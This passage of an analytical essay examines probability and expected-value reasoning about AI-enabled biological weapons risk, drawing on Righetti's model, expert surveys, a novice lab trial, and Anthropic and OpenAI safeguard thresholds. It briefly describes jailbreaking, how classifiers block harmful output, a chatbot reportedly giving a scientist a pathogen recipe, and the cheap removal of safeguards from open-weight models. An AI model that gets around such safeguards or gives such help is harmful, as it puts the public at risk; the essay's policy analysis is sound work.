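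Righetti doesn't give the mean, but we can estimate it from the figures he does give. The calculation below is not his. It assumes that the simulated results follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve when one plots it on a scale where each step multiplies by ten. The width of the curve, σ, follows from the two ends of the 90% interval:

σ = ln(305,000 ÷ 1,200) ÷ (2 × 1.645) ≈ 1.68.

The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by e raised to the power σ²/2:

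14,000 × e^(1.68²/2) ≈ 58,000 deaths a year.

That is about four times the figure Righetti calls expected deaths. The same method raises his estimate without the AI capabilities from 2,000 deaths to about 8,000. The increase he attributes to AI is then about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000, valued at about $440 billion instead of about $100 billion.

The 1.05% also seems to be a median. On the same assumption, the mean annual probability is about 2.6%. Someone who accepted Righetti's whole range of uncertainty and had to bet on an epidemic next year should use the mean, because it averages over that whole range. Multiplying 2.6% by 2.5 million deaths gives 65,000 expected deaths a year, close to the 58,000 from the first method.

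So far this suggests that Righetti understated the case for safeguards, but the mean has a serious weakness. About half of the 58,000 comes from the worst 5% of the simulations, in which several factors are near the top of their ranges at once, and nobody has good evidence about how likely that is. Righetti illustrated the problem for his reviewers with a lognormal distribution of deaths from 100,000 to 10 million. Its mean is 2.7 million, but this falls to 1.7 million if one rules out epidemics that kill more than 10 million. A judgement about the most extreme outcomes can therefore change the mean more than years of research on the middle of the distribution.

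The median barely moves when the extreme values change, which is a reason to prefer it, but using it in an expected-value argument gives those values almost no weight without saying why. It would be better to report the mean and the share of it that comes from the worst cases, so that anyone who finds those cases incredible can openly exclude them. Some critics consider all such probabilities too unreliable to use.

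### The survey of 2025

Forecasters can also skip the factors and estimate the final probability directly. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The death threshold is ten times Righetti's, but the epidemic can also begin with a state, a large group or a laboratory accident.

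The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. The Institute then asked the experts to suppose that AI had matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments, and the median rose to 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The survey did not produce an estimate of deaths, but we can derive a minimum. Every epidemic that counts kills more than 100,000 people, so a chance of 0.3% implies an expected toll of more than

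0.003 × 100,000 = 300 deaths a year,

and a chance of 1.5% implies more than 1,500. The increase in probability is therefore worth at least 1,200 lives a year. The true expectation is probably much higher, because some epidemics would kill millions. If the average were 2.5 million, as Righetti assumes for his somewhat different event, an increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean 30,000 deaths a year.

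The survey also reports medians, but they don't have the problem that Righetti's does. His median is the middle result of one person's many simulations, while the survey's is the middle answer among many people, so the 0.3% is a probability that some expert, or somebody very close to one, actually believes. Multiplying it by a number of deaths gives that person's expected value. A group's average could still be far above its median if a few members gave very high answers.

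The experts expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk. In another scenario, AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of an epidemic was 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%, when they also supposed that AI companies had taken measures against "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into giving answers it is supposed to refuse) and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

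Unlike the other estimates, these answers come close to giving a Δp for a specific precaution. The two measures together reduce the probability by 0.85 percentage points, which would save at least 850 lives a year. At Righetti's $8.75 million per life, they would be worth up to about $7.4 billion a year, and probably much more, since 850 is a minimum. The calculation applies only to a world in which half of all non-experts have already learned from AI how to make a virus. It also covers the two measures as a package, so a government could not use it to decide whether to spend more on checking DNA orders or on securing AI models.

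Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts' estimate is not necessarily 1.5% now, even though the condition they were asked about has come true. An expert who thought AI would not pass the test until the 2030s may have had in mind a far more capable system than o3. On learning that o3 had passed, that expert could reasonably decide either that the danger was closer than they had thought or that the test was a poorer sign of danger. To choose between these conclusions, we need to know whether a model that does well on virologists' questions can also help a beginner do laboratory work.

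### What happened when novices tried

In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

About 5.2% of the participants with AI completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference well within what chance could produce. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a substantial benefit, no benefit and a somewhat lower chance of success.

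The trial bears on Righetti's first test, which requires an increase of 10 percentage points. Four people finished with AI and five finished without it. A standard calculation from those counts gives a 95% range for the effect of AI, from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 7. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of Righetti's threshold, at least for people like the participants working under the trial's conditions. But the trial was too small to rule out a rise of 3 or 4 points, which would raise his 1% success rate for STEM graduates to 4% or 5%.

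If we put the smaller effect into his model, so that AI made STEM graduates and everyone else 1.4 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and changed nothing else, the annual probability of an epidemic would rise only from about 0.15% to 0.17%. That is far below 1.05%, though it is a rough illustration, because an advantage on one task could grow over a series of tasks, or disappear if a single difficult task stops nearly everybody.

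The comparison group, which worked without AI, finished 6.6% of the time, more than six times Righetti's estimate of 1% for STEM graduates. The 6.6% can't directly replace his estimate, because his applies to people who must produce a working virus and may give up early, whereas the participants had a functioning laboratory and a set of defined tasks. Still, if novices are better at this work than he assumed, the danger without AI is greater and AI can add less to it.

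Anyone who had raised their estimate to 1.5% because o3 matched the virologists had good reason to lower it again after this trial. Models from the same period could diagnose a failed experiment in writing, but they did not help noticeably more beginners finish the work. The 2025 result applies only to those models, though. Developers have since released more capable ones, so the benefit could be larger in 2026.

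In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its survey by asking forecasters to predict the result of this trial. These predictions test judgement better than the survey did, because a trial produces results within months, whereas even ten years without an epidemic would provide little evidence for choosing between 0.3% and 1.5%. A forecaster who correctly predicts the result of a laboratory trial has shown some understanding of L but may still know nothing about who would want to cause an epidemic.

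### The number that no capability test measures

The answer to that question is R in Righetti's model. He says it was especially difficult to estimate, and he tried several methods. He looked for past plotters with a science degree who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one, and found about two in thirty years, which he converted to roughly 0.01 attempts per million people a year. He noted that Americans try to assassinate their president at a rate of about 0.1 per million, and thought that attempts to cause an epidemic might be about as frequent. An estimate based on how many people hold extreme beliefs, and how many extremists act on them, went as low as 0.00002 per million. Some of the experts and superforecasters he surveyed gave answers as high as 100 per million, which he thought unreasonable.

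The highest of these figures is 5 million times the lowest. Righetti chose 0.03 per million for STEM graduates, or about one person in 33 million each year, with an interval that extends tenfold in each direction. An appendix to the same report gives about one in a billion for any given person, a thirtieth of that rate. He acknowledges that the estimate requires subjective judgement, but a reader who sees only the final 1.05% could not tell how much it depends on a choice among numbers like these.

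Better historical records would help only up to a point. Police forces don't have to report every plot they stop, and may prefer not to. For the poison ricin, Righetti counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told him that the true number of people who intend to use it is above ten a year, at least thirty times as many. Interest in a weapon can also change quickly. Attacks by jihadists in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s. But the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons, even though it showed how much harm a virus can do.

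The effects of ability and intent also multiply. When Righetti raised only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates, to 10%, the median death toll stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their willingness to try, to one in a million, it stayed below 33,000. When he raised both, it passed 100,000. A laboratory trial can detect a change in the success rate but not in willingness, because its participants are volunteers who don't want to hurt anybody. Two AI models with identical test scores could therefore pose very different risks if one became available when many more people wanted to cause an epidemic.

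To apply the hundredfold test to this factor, suppose that the people who could cause an epidemic are a hundred times less willing to try than Righetti believes. The increase in annual probability due to AI falls from 0.9 percentage points to 0.009. The value of preventing it falls from about $440 billion a year to $4.4 billion using the mean, or from $100 billion to $1 billion using his median. With either the mean or the median, a safeguard that removed the whole increase for $10 billion a year would be well worth buying before the cut but not after it. One that cost $50 million would be worth buying in every case. Righetti's conclusion thus depends on a probability that evidence could change, as an expected-value argument should. The evidence that would change it most is in police and intelligence files, and he suggests that government agencies with access to private information may be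 able to narrow the range.

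## What kind of argument do AI companies' biological safety thresholds make?

An AI company has to choose a model's protections before police files can show how many people would misuse it. Anthropic faced this decision in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). The company's earlier models had all run under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds defences against persistent attempts to get round the refusals and against theft of the model. Anthropic reserves it for models that could significantly help people with a basic STEM education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

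Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 could do this. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company applied the stronger protections because "we could not rule out the need" for them. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model that can significantly help people with basic training to acquire such weapons needs ASL-3 protections.
2. Until Anthropic has determined that a model is sufficiently far below that mark, it must protect the model as if it had reached it.
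3. Anthropic has not determined this about Claude Opus 4.
4. Therefore Claude Opus 4 gets ASL-3 protections.

The second premise, which Anthropic restated when it announced the decision, reverses the usual burden of proof. Normally a company would release a product with ordinary protections unless somebody showed that it was dangerous. Under Anthropic's rule, an inconclusive test is a reason to use heavier protections.

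That premise also contains no probability. The conclusion would have been the same whether the testers thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4 had the dangerous capability or a 0.4% chance, as long as they couldn't exclude it. Read this way, the argument is probability-insensitive, though the bare possibility concerns what a model can do rather than whether a pandemic will happen.

Anthropic applied the rule less literally. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4 and kept the smaller model under ASL-2. Nobody could have proved that Sonnet 4 was harmless, but its improvement on weapons-related tests was modest. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of those tests, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards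 at Anthropic* that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". "Close enough" is a rough judgement of likelihood, and if the chance had seemed a hundred times lower, Anthropic would probably have treated Opus 4 like Sonnet 4.

But the decision also depends on how likely a catastrophe is if a model has the capability. Anthropic had settled that question when it chose the threshold. If it had learned in May 2025 that would-be attackers were a hundred times rarer than it thought, the four steps above would still have led to the same conclusion, and only a review of the threshold could have changed it. Outsiders can't easily conduct that review, because Anthropic withholds the details of the attacks it has in mind to avoid encouraging them.

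Anthropic's response was limited too. It still released Opus 4, but added classifiers, which are separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic did not design them to block single facts that anyone can look up. Organisations that passed Anthropic's checks could get exemptions, and Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that it was below the threshold. This is close to the modest argument for withholding specific, hard-to-find help from anonymous users, which was the argument most likely to pass both of Hansson's tests.

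### OpenAI's precautionary "High"

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which required extra safeguards. The company wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its decision "a precautionary approach". It gave the same reasoning for GPT-5.

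As worded, the argument would also apply to a spelling checker. OpenAI has no definitive evidence that one could help a novice to make a weapon either, and nobody would put biological safeguards on it. There must be some evidence that the danger is real, even if it is not definitive. A month earlier, OpenAI had said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach High. It admitted that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, but wanted to prepare "given the stakes". It also thought it unacceptable to wait and see whether an attack happened before choosing safeguards.

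Together, these statements make a better argument. The system might well be able to help a novice, the harm could be very large, and the safeguards are a small burden by comparison, so OpenAI should apply them before it is sure. This is an expected-value argument without numbers. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) seems to have reasoned this way when he said that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous.

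OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if there is an identifiable route from it to severe harm, if OpenAI can measure the capability, and if the harm would be immediate or irremediable. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it with the tools of about 2021. This resembles Hansson's test of alternative causes. None of the criteria concerns how likely the harm is.

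OpenAI considers likelihood when it sets the thresholds. It associates High in biology with a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of attacks using known agents, though it gives no figure for "significant". It also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. Attackers could then use the rival's model, so OpenAI's safeguards would remove less of the danger. OpenAI must first find that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Someone who argued from possibility alone would have no reason to make this exception.

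### How a risk threshold could set a capability threshold

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrast these with risk thresholds, which set the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. Under American aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, AI companies did not appear to have any such limits.

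Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, because a capability matters only for the harm it could lead to. But they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the direct basis for a release decision, and that a company facing a risk threshold would have an incentive to produce low estimates. The two official assessments of the Kansas laboratory showed how much room there can be to lower an estimate. They therefore recommend that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding on a release.

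OpenAI has published the severity half of a risk threshold. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. The first version, from 2023, used the same economic figure but referred only to severe harm to "many individuals". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, covers much smaller events, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework*, but OpenAI was still citing the 2025 version in September.

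The two parts of the 2025 definition set very different levels of harm. At the $8.75 million per death that Righetti uses, $200 billion is equivalent to about 23,000 deaths, whereas "thousands" could mean as few as 2,000. Anyone who wants to turn the definition into a risk threshold has to choose one of these levels and add a probability.

Suppose a regulator decides that AI may raise the annual chance of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths by at most 0.1 percentage points. On Righetti's central values, each additional 1% of STEM graduates who could make a known virus adds about 0.03 points, if nothing else changes. The limit on risk then becomes a limit on capability:

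0.1 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 3.

A model would cross the threshold if it enabled about three in every hundred STEM graduates to succeed where they would otherwise have failed. A laboratory trial could test whether a model does this.

This threshold would move if the evidence changed. If would-be attackers were a hundred times rarer, a model could enable every STEM graduate in the world to make a virus and still add only about 0.03 percentage points, so the regulator would not need the threshold. OpenAI sets its High threshold at "meaningful" assistance, and Anthropic set ASL-3 at "significantly" assisting. Neither word shows how far the company would move its threshold if it learned that attackers were that much rarer. OpenAI says in its governance document that it estimates the probability of harm from biological weapons, but the document's tiers describe only capabilities.

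### What the safeguards cost

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its classifiers added "only moderate compute overhead". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that they account for close to 5% of the cost of inference (running a model to answer users) in some models.

A rough calculation shows how little the classifiers would have to achieve at that price. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on inference, so that classifiers cost it $500 million. Righetti's average epidemic kills 2.5 million people, a loss of about $22 trillion at his value per death. The break-even reduction in annual probability is

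$500 million ÷ $22 trillion ≈ 1 in 44,000.

Righetti estimates that AI able to pass both of his tests would add 0.9 percentage points to the annual probability, or about 1 in 110. The classifiers would be worth their cost if they removed only one four-hundredth of that added risk. If the added risk were a hundred times smaller, they would have to remove a quarter of it, which is still conceivable. If it were ten thousand times smaller, even removing all of it would not justify the cost. So a company can act on a danger it "cannot rule out" without much risk of wasting money, as long as the response stays this cheap. If ten companies each paid $500 million to guard against the same danger, together they would have to remove ten times as much risk to justify the total cost.

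Besides using computing power, classifiers block some legitimate questions, and a biologist who can't get an answer may lose days of work. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released to approved organisations on 30 October 2026, provides some evidence of how much the safeguards withhold. It has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI lets it answer more questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions in a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. The test consists of sensitive questions, so an ordinary biologist would meet far fewer refusals.

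Vetting users reduces this problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all run programmes that give approved users more access, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). But OpenAI requires organisations to show a legitimate scientific mission and control over who uses the model, so a capable researcher with no institution is unlikely to get that access.

Some other safeguards cost much more. Constantin puts the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring, introduced after Astra came close to the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, at about 20%. In biology, the level above High is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or if it can make a regulated or new threat by operating laboratory equipment without human help. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a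 model until it has specified adequate safeguards. A halt could delay medical research and cost the company billions of dollars. "We cannot rule it out" is a much weaker reason for a halt than for a classifier, unless somebody also estimates how likely the danger is.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic now distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. This level is much like the older ASL-3 threshold and concerns known types of weapon, while CB-2 concerns new ones.

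In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2 in July, and Claude Opus 5.5 at the same level in September. It gave the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5.

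Anthropic handled doubt about Mythos 5 differently from doubt about Opus 4. Its May 2025 rule required stronger protections unless a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If Anthropic had applied that rule to the CB-2 threshold, a "much less clear" judgement would probably have meant treating Mythos 5 as if it had crossed it. Instead, the company weighed the evidence and decided that the model had not. *Section 2*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic system card (the safety report published with a model), explains that since February 2026 the company's policy has focused less on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk.

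That brings Anthropic closer to an expected-value argument, but it also gives the company more discretion. gentic.news argues that the process is biased towards finding that a model has not crossed CB-2. It also reports that Anthropic deployed protections aimed at both levels for Mythos 5 anyway. If so, the finding mattered less for that model than it seems.

OpenAI still treats some uncertain results as signs of danger. On the test with the sensitive questions, GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% correctly, just under the 80% that OpenAI takes as a sign of High capability. Because safety training may hide what a model knows, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. That score was 85%, and with this adjustment the model passed the mark on three of four tests. OpenAI classified it as High but not Critical. The adjustment may overstate the model's knowledge, but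 it is a stated rule that outsiders can examine, which is an advantage over the claim that "we could not rule it out".

### Can a company ever rule out the danger?

No test can cover every user and every question, so a company that has to rule out its AI giving dangerous help seems to face the impossible demand for proof that Schneier complained about.

Weaker models met Anthropic's standard, as Sonnet 4 shows. Meeting it gets harder as models improve, because they get top scores on the tests that were used to clear earlier models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3 but thought the process behind such decisions was "breaking down". Anthropic had said in 2025 that it might remove the protections from Opus 4. By the autumn of 2026 it was applying similar ones even to a mid-sized model, so the protections against known weapons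 have become more or less permanent.

A company could satisfy the standard if it stated how large an effect it had to rule out. For example, the trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to rule out an increase at the threshold of three additional graduates in a hundred, but roughly 960 participants would be enough at similar success rates. Such a trial would be expensive, and developers might release better models before it ended, but the demand is finite. Further testing can also show that a model has the capability the company could not rule out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for Astra. Less than four weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded from more tests that the model had reached that level.

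Other critics worry instead that the standard is too easy to satisfy because the company writes it. Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but had not publicly done so when it released Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that a later revision of the policy had replaced that commitment. The CB-2 threshold, which used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now meets it only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold sounds harder to reach, and it isn't obvious that Mythos 5 would have stayed below the old one.

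The tests are open to a similar complaint. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was below CB-2, and criticised Anthropic's dependence on labour-intensive tests. It knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the company's internal safety group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the company's standard for High safeguards "super vague", because the safeguards need only "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

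Companies can reply that they have used their discretion to be more careful than the evidence required. NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for doing this with ChatGPT agent. Publishing a threshold also allows outsiders to notice when it changes, as ConductAtlas did. These are fair points, but both of the 2025 decisions concerned safeguards that placed a fairly small burden on the companies. A company has a much stronger motive to find that a model is below the threshold when crossing it would mean halting development.

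Both objections can therefore be right, about different thresholds. A company may never be able to show that a model is below the lower threshold, and may too easily persuade itself that a model is below the higher one. Stating the limit as a probability would help with both problems, because the company would know what it had to show and would find it harder to change the limit unnoticed. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set that limit, since it involves deciding how much danger the public should accept in exchange for AI's benefits.

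## Which kind of argument do public warnings about AI and biological weapons make?

Laws and public spending depend more on what executives and scientists tell the public than on a company's safety threshold, which binds only that company. In January 2026 Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, in which he calls biology the area that worries him most. Near the start he says he does not mean to convey certainty or even likelihood. But his section on biology makes several claims about how likely an attack is, along with others that would hold however unlikely an attack was.

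### Ability and motive

Amodei argues that large-scale destruction requires both ability and motive. Today, someone able to release a plague is probably a molecular biologist with a PhD and a promising career to lose, and such people seldom want to kill strangers. A disturbed loner may want to, but lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI could make the loner able to do it by giving step-by-step help over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer.

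This is a claim about probability. It holds only if AI makes more people capable of an attack and those people are at least as willing to attempt one as the people who were already capable. Righetti assumed roughly the opposite about willingness, since he thought people with biology PhDs were the most likely to try.

The disagreement greatly affects the estimated risk. Righetti's figures for AI that passes both of his tests give about a 0.7% chance of an epidemic each year if willingness stays as it was before AI. If everyone were as willing as he thinks the PhDs are, the chance would be about 7%. If Amodei is right that less trained people are more willing, it would be higher still.

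Amodei mentions three cases of skilled people who wanted to kill: Theodore Kaczynski (the mathematician known as the Unabomber), Aum Shinrikyo, and Bruce Ivins (the biodefence researcher who seems to have sent the anthrax letters). He uses them to show that such people exist but are rare. We can't infer from them how many unskilled people would choose a pandemic over a gun. He also thinks none of them used a contagious agent because none was able to. That may be right, but the record would look the same if they had not wanted to start an epidemic they could not control.

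In the essay's one estimate of uplift, Amodei says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. If the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues measured the same thing, its results are compatible with a doubling on a typical task but not with a tripling. The resulting risk also depends on the starting probability. Tripling Righetti's 0.15% a year gives 0.45%, while tripling one in a million gives three in a million.

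### "It only has to materialize once"

Amodei worries that if many malicious people have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Later he adds that even if the motive is extremely rare, "it only has to materialize once".

He is right about the consequences. A single release of a contagious virus could kill millions, so a safeguard that stops 99 attackers in 100 may still fail to prevent a catastrophe. But the remark gives no estimate of how long it would take for an attacker to get past the safeguard.

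Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people are able to attack, that each has the same chance *q* of trying in a given year, and that they decide independently. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

| Each person's yearly chance of trying | Chance of an attempt in one year | Chance in five years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | About 10% | 39% | 10 years |
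| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 5% | 100 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.05% | 10,000 years |

In every row, the motive is extremely rare and only has to materialize once. A government should expect an attempt within a decade or so in the top row, while the average wait in the bottom row is longer than recorded history. All the rows fall within the range of estimates that Righetti had to choose from.

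Not every attempt would start an epidemic. If one in five does, as Righetti estimates, the 10% in the top row falls to about 2%.

The calculation treats *q* as fixed, which is unfair to Amodei, who points out that the motives of disturbed people can change "for any reason or no reason". Suppose that *q* is normally 1 in 10 billion, but that each year there is a 1% chance that a new ideology or a much-publicised attack makes people a thousand times more willing. In such a year the chance of an attempt is about 10%. The overall annual chance is then

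0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.11%,

about eleven times the figure for a normal year. Nearly all the danger comes from the rare bad years, and a quiet decade would tell us little about them. This is a good reason not to rely on the low willingness of the past. It still requires somebody to defend the 1%.

### Adding up the risk

Amodei says he would bet against an attack happening the moment one becomes widely possible. But he claims that when we add up the risk over millions of people and a few years, there is "a serious risk of a major attack". This is the part of his essay closest to an expected-value argument. Multiplying people by years is the right method, but it can't produce an estimate without a value for *q*.

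We can work backwards to find the *q* that Amodei's conclusion requires. Let "serious" mean a 10% chance, "millions" mean 3 million capable people and "a few years" mean three. If one attempt in five starts an epidemic, each capable person needs a yearly chance of trying of about 1 in 17 million. Righetti's figure for STEM graduates is 1 in 33 million, and he supposes that AI would double it, which gives almost exactly the required rate. Amodei's conclusion is therefore not far-fetched, but it needs about three times as many capable people as Righetti expects. With only one million, the chance over three years falls to a little over 3%.

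If people were a hundred times less willing to attack, the 10% would become 0.1%, and few would still call the risk of an attack within a few years serious. Evidence could overturn Amodei's claim on this point, although he doesn't say what evidence would be enough.

### The size of the loss, and the objection that few would try

Another argument in Amodei's essay applies however low the probability is. After describing "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, he writes that these risks are obscure and may seem unlikely, but that their consequences are so large that we should take them seriously. Existing enzymes might be unable to break mirror organisms down, so in the worst case they could crowd out all other life. Nobody has made one, but scientists who warned about them in 2024 thought that mirror bacteria could plausibly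 exist within one to a few decades, and Amodei suggests that AI far more capable than today's could shorten that time.

This is a possibility argument, because the size of the loss stays the same however small its probability. It is an adequate reason to pay attention, since a few scientists can study mirror life at little cost, but it would be a poor reason for an expensive restriction on AI.

Amodei also says the best objection to his case is that people may not use AI this way even if they could. A biological attack might infect the attacker. It doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and it is hard to aim at a chosen victim. It may also take months of careful work, which may require more patience than most disturbed people have.

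He answers that this is "very flimsy protection to rely on". He notes that people have already used AI in other kinds of attack, that ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers prepare for a long time, and that more selective weapons might one day attract people who want to kill a particular group. These points refute the claim that the probability is zero. But someone who puts *q* at 1 in 10 billion could accept all of them, raise the estimate tenfold, and still get only a 0.1% chance of an attempt each year.

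Amodei's recommendations suggest that he is weighing the burden of each precaution. He wants AI companies to run classifiers, which are fairly cheap. He wants governments to begin by requiring companies to disclose more about their models, and to pass narrower laws once clearer thresholds of risk are reached, which he thinks may happen soon for biological weapons. He also supports a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, citing a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Elsewhere in the essay he rejects the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity is at stake. Someone who followed Cheney's one per cent doctrine would take the more burdensome steps without waiting for clearer evidence.

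### Guerra and the case for acting early

Other warnings rest on what AI can already do. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a sealed container into the office building beside the White House. Inside were a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly. According to RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe and advice on weather and targets. The demonstration may have shown that a trained scientist could get dangerous advice from a chatbot, but it didn't show whether a beginner could use it or how many people would want to.

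Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist, leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) starts from an experiment, published in *Science* in August 2026, in which an AI model designed new viruses that infect bacteria. Guerra observes that almost all modern bioterrorist attacks have used substances such as anthrax and ricin, which do not pass from person to person. Newly designed viruses could spread, she writes, and "could even spark a pandemic".

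She gives no probability, and she acknowledges that AI models cannot yet design viruses that infect people and that the work on the bacterial viruses required elite scientists with excellent equipment. She wants action now because there is still time to build defences before the danger becomes undeniable.

The argument from lead time deserves more attention than the word "could". If a screening system takes five years to build and a dangerous capability arrives in three, a government that starts today will be unprotected for two years, while one that waits for proof will be unprotected for five. Guerra and colleagues make this argument for a set of nine safeguards in a RAND report (2026). Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the report, says that nobody knows how fast the capabilities will advance or who will exploit them first, and that the strategy is "robust across a range of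 future possibilities".

But the range also includes a future in which the capability never arrives, or arrives and nobody misuses it. Money spent only on stopping attacks would then be wasted. Lead time determines when a government has to decide, but the government still needs a rough probability to decide well. If the capability were a hundred times less likely to arrive, it might be sensible to wait before funding the most expensive safeguards.

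Some of Guerra's measures would be worth having anyway. She wants an early-warning system for outbreaks and a faster response to them, and gives the example of rapid funding for a vaccine against an Ebola outbreak in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Natural outbreaks alone would justify much of the cost, as with Henderson's public-health staff in 1999. The missing probability matters most for her proposal to restrict access to data about dangerous viruses, which she admits could mean "slowing the science that saves lives".

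In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra explains why the number is missing. Getting information from a model is one small step, and an attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Researchers cannot safely test that whole sequence, so they study parts of it.

Her team has also studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It found that they were comparable in capability to the leading models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". This lowers Δp for a classifier on any one company's model, because an attacker may be able to download a similar model that has no classifier.

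### Kaelber's middle position

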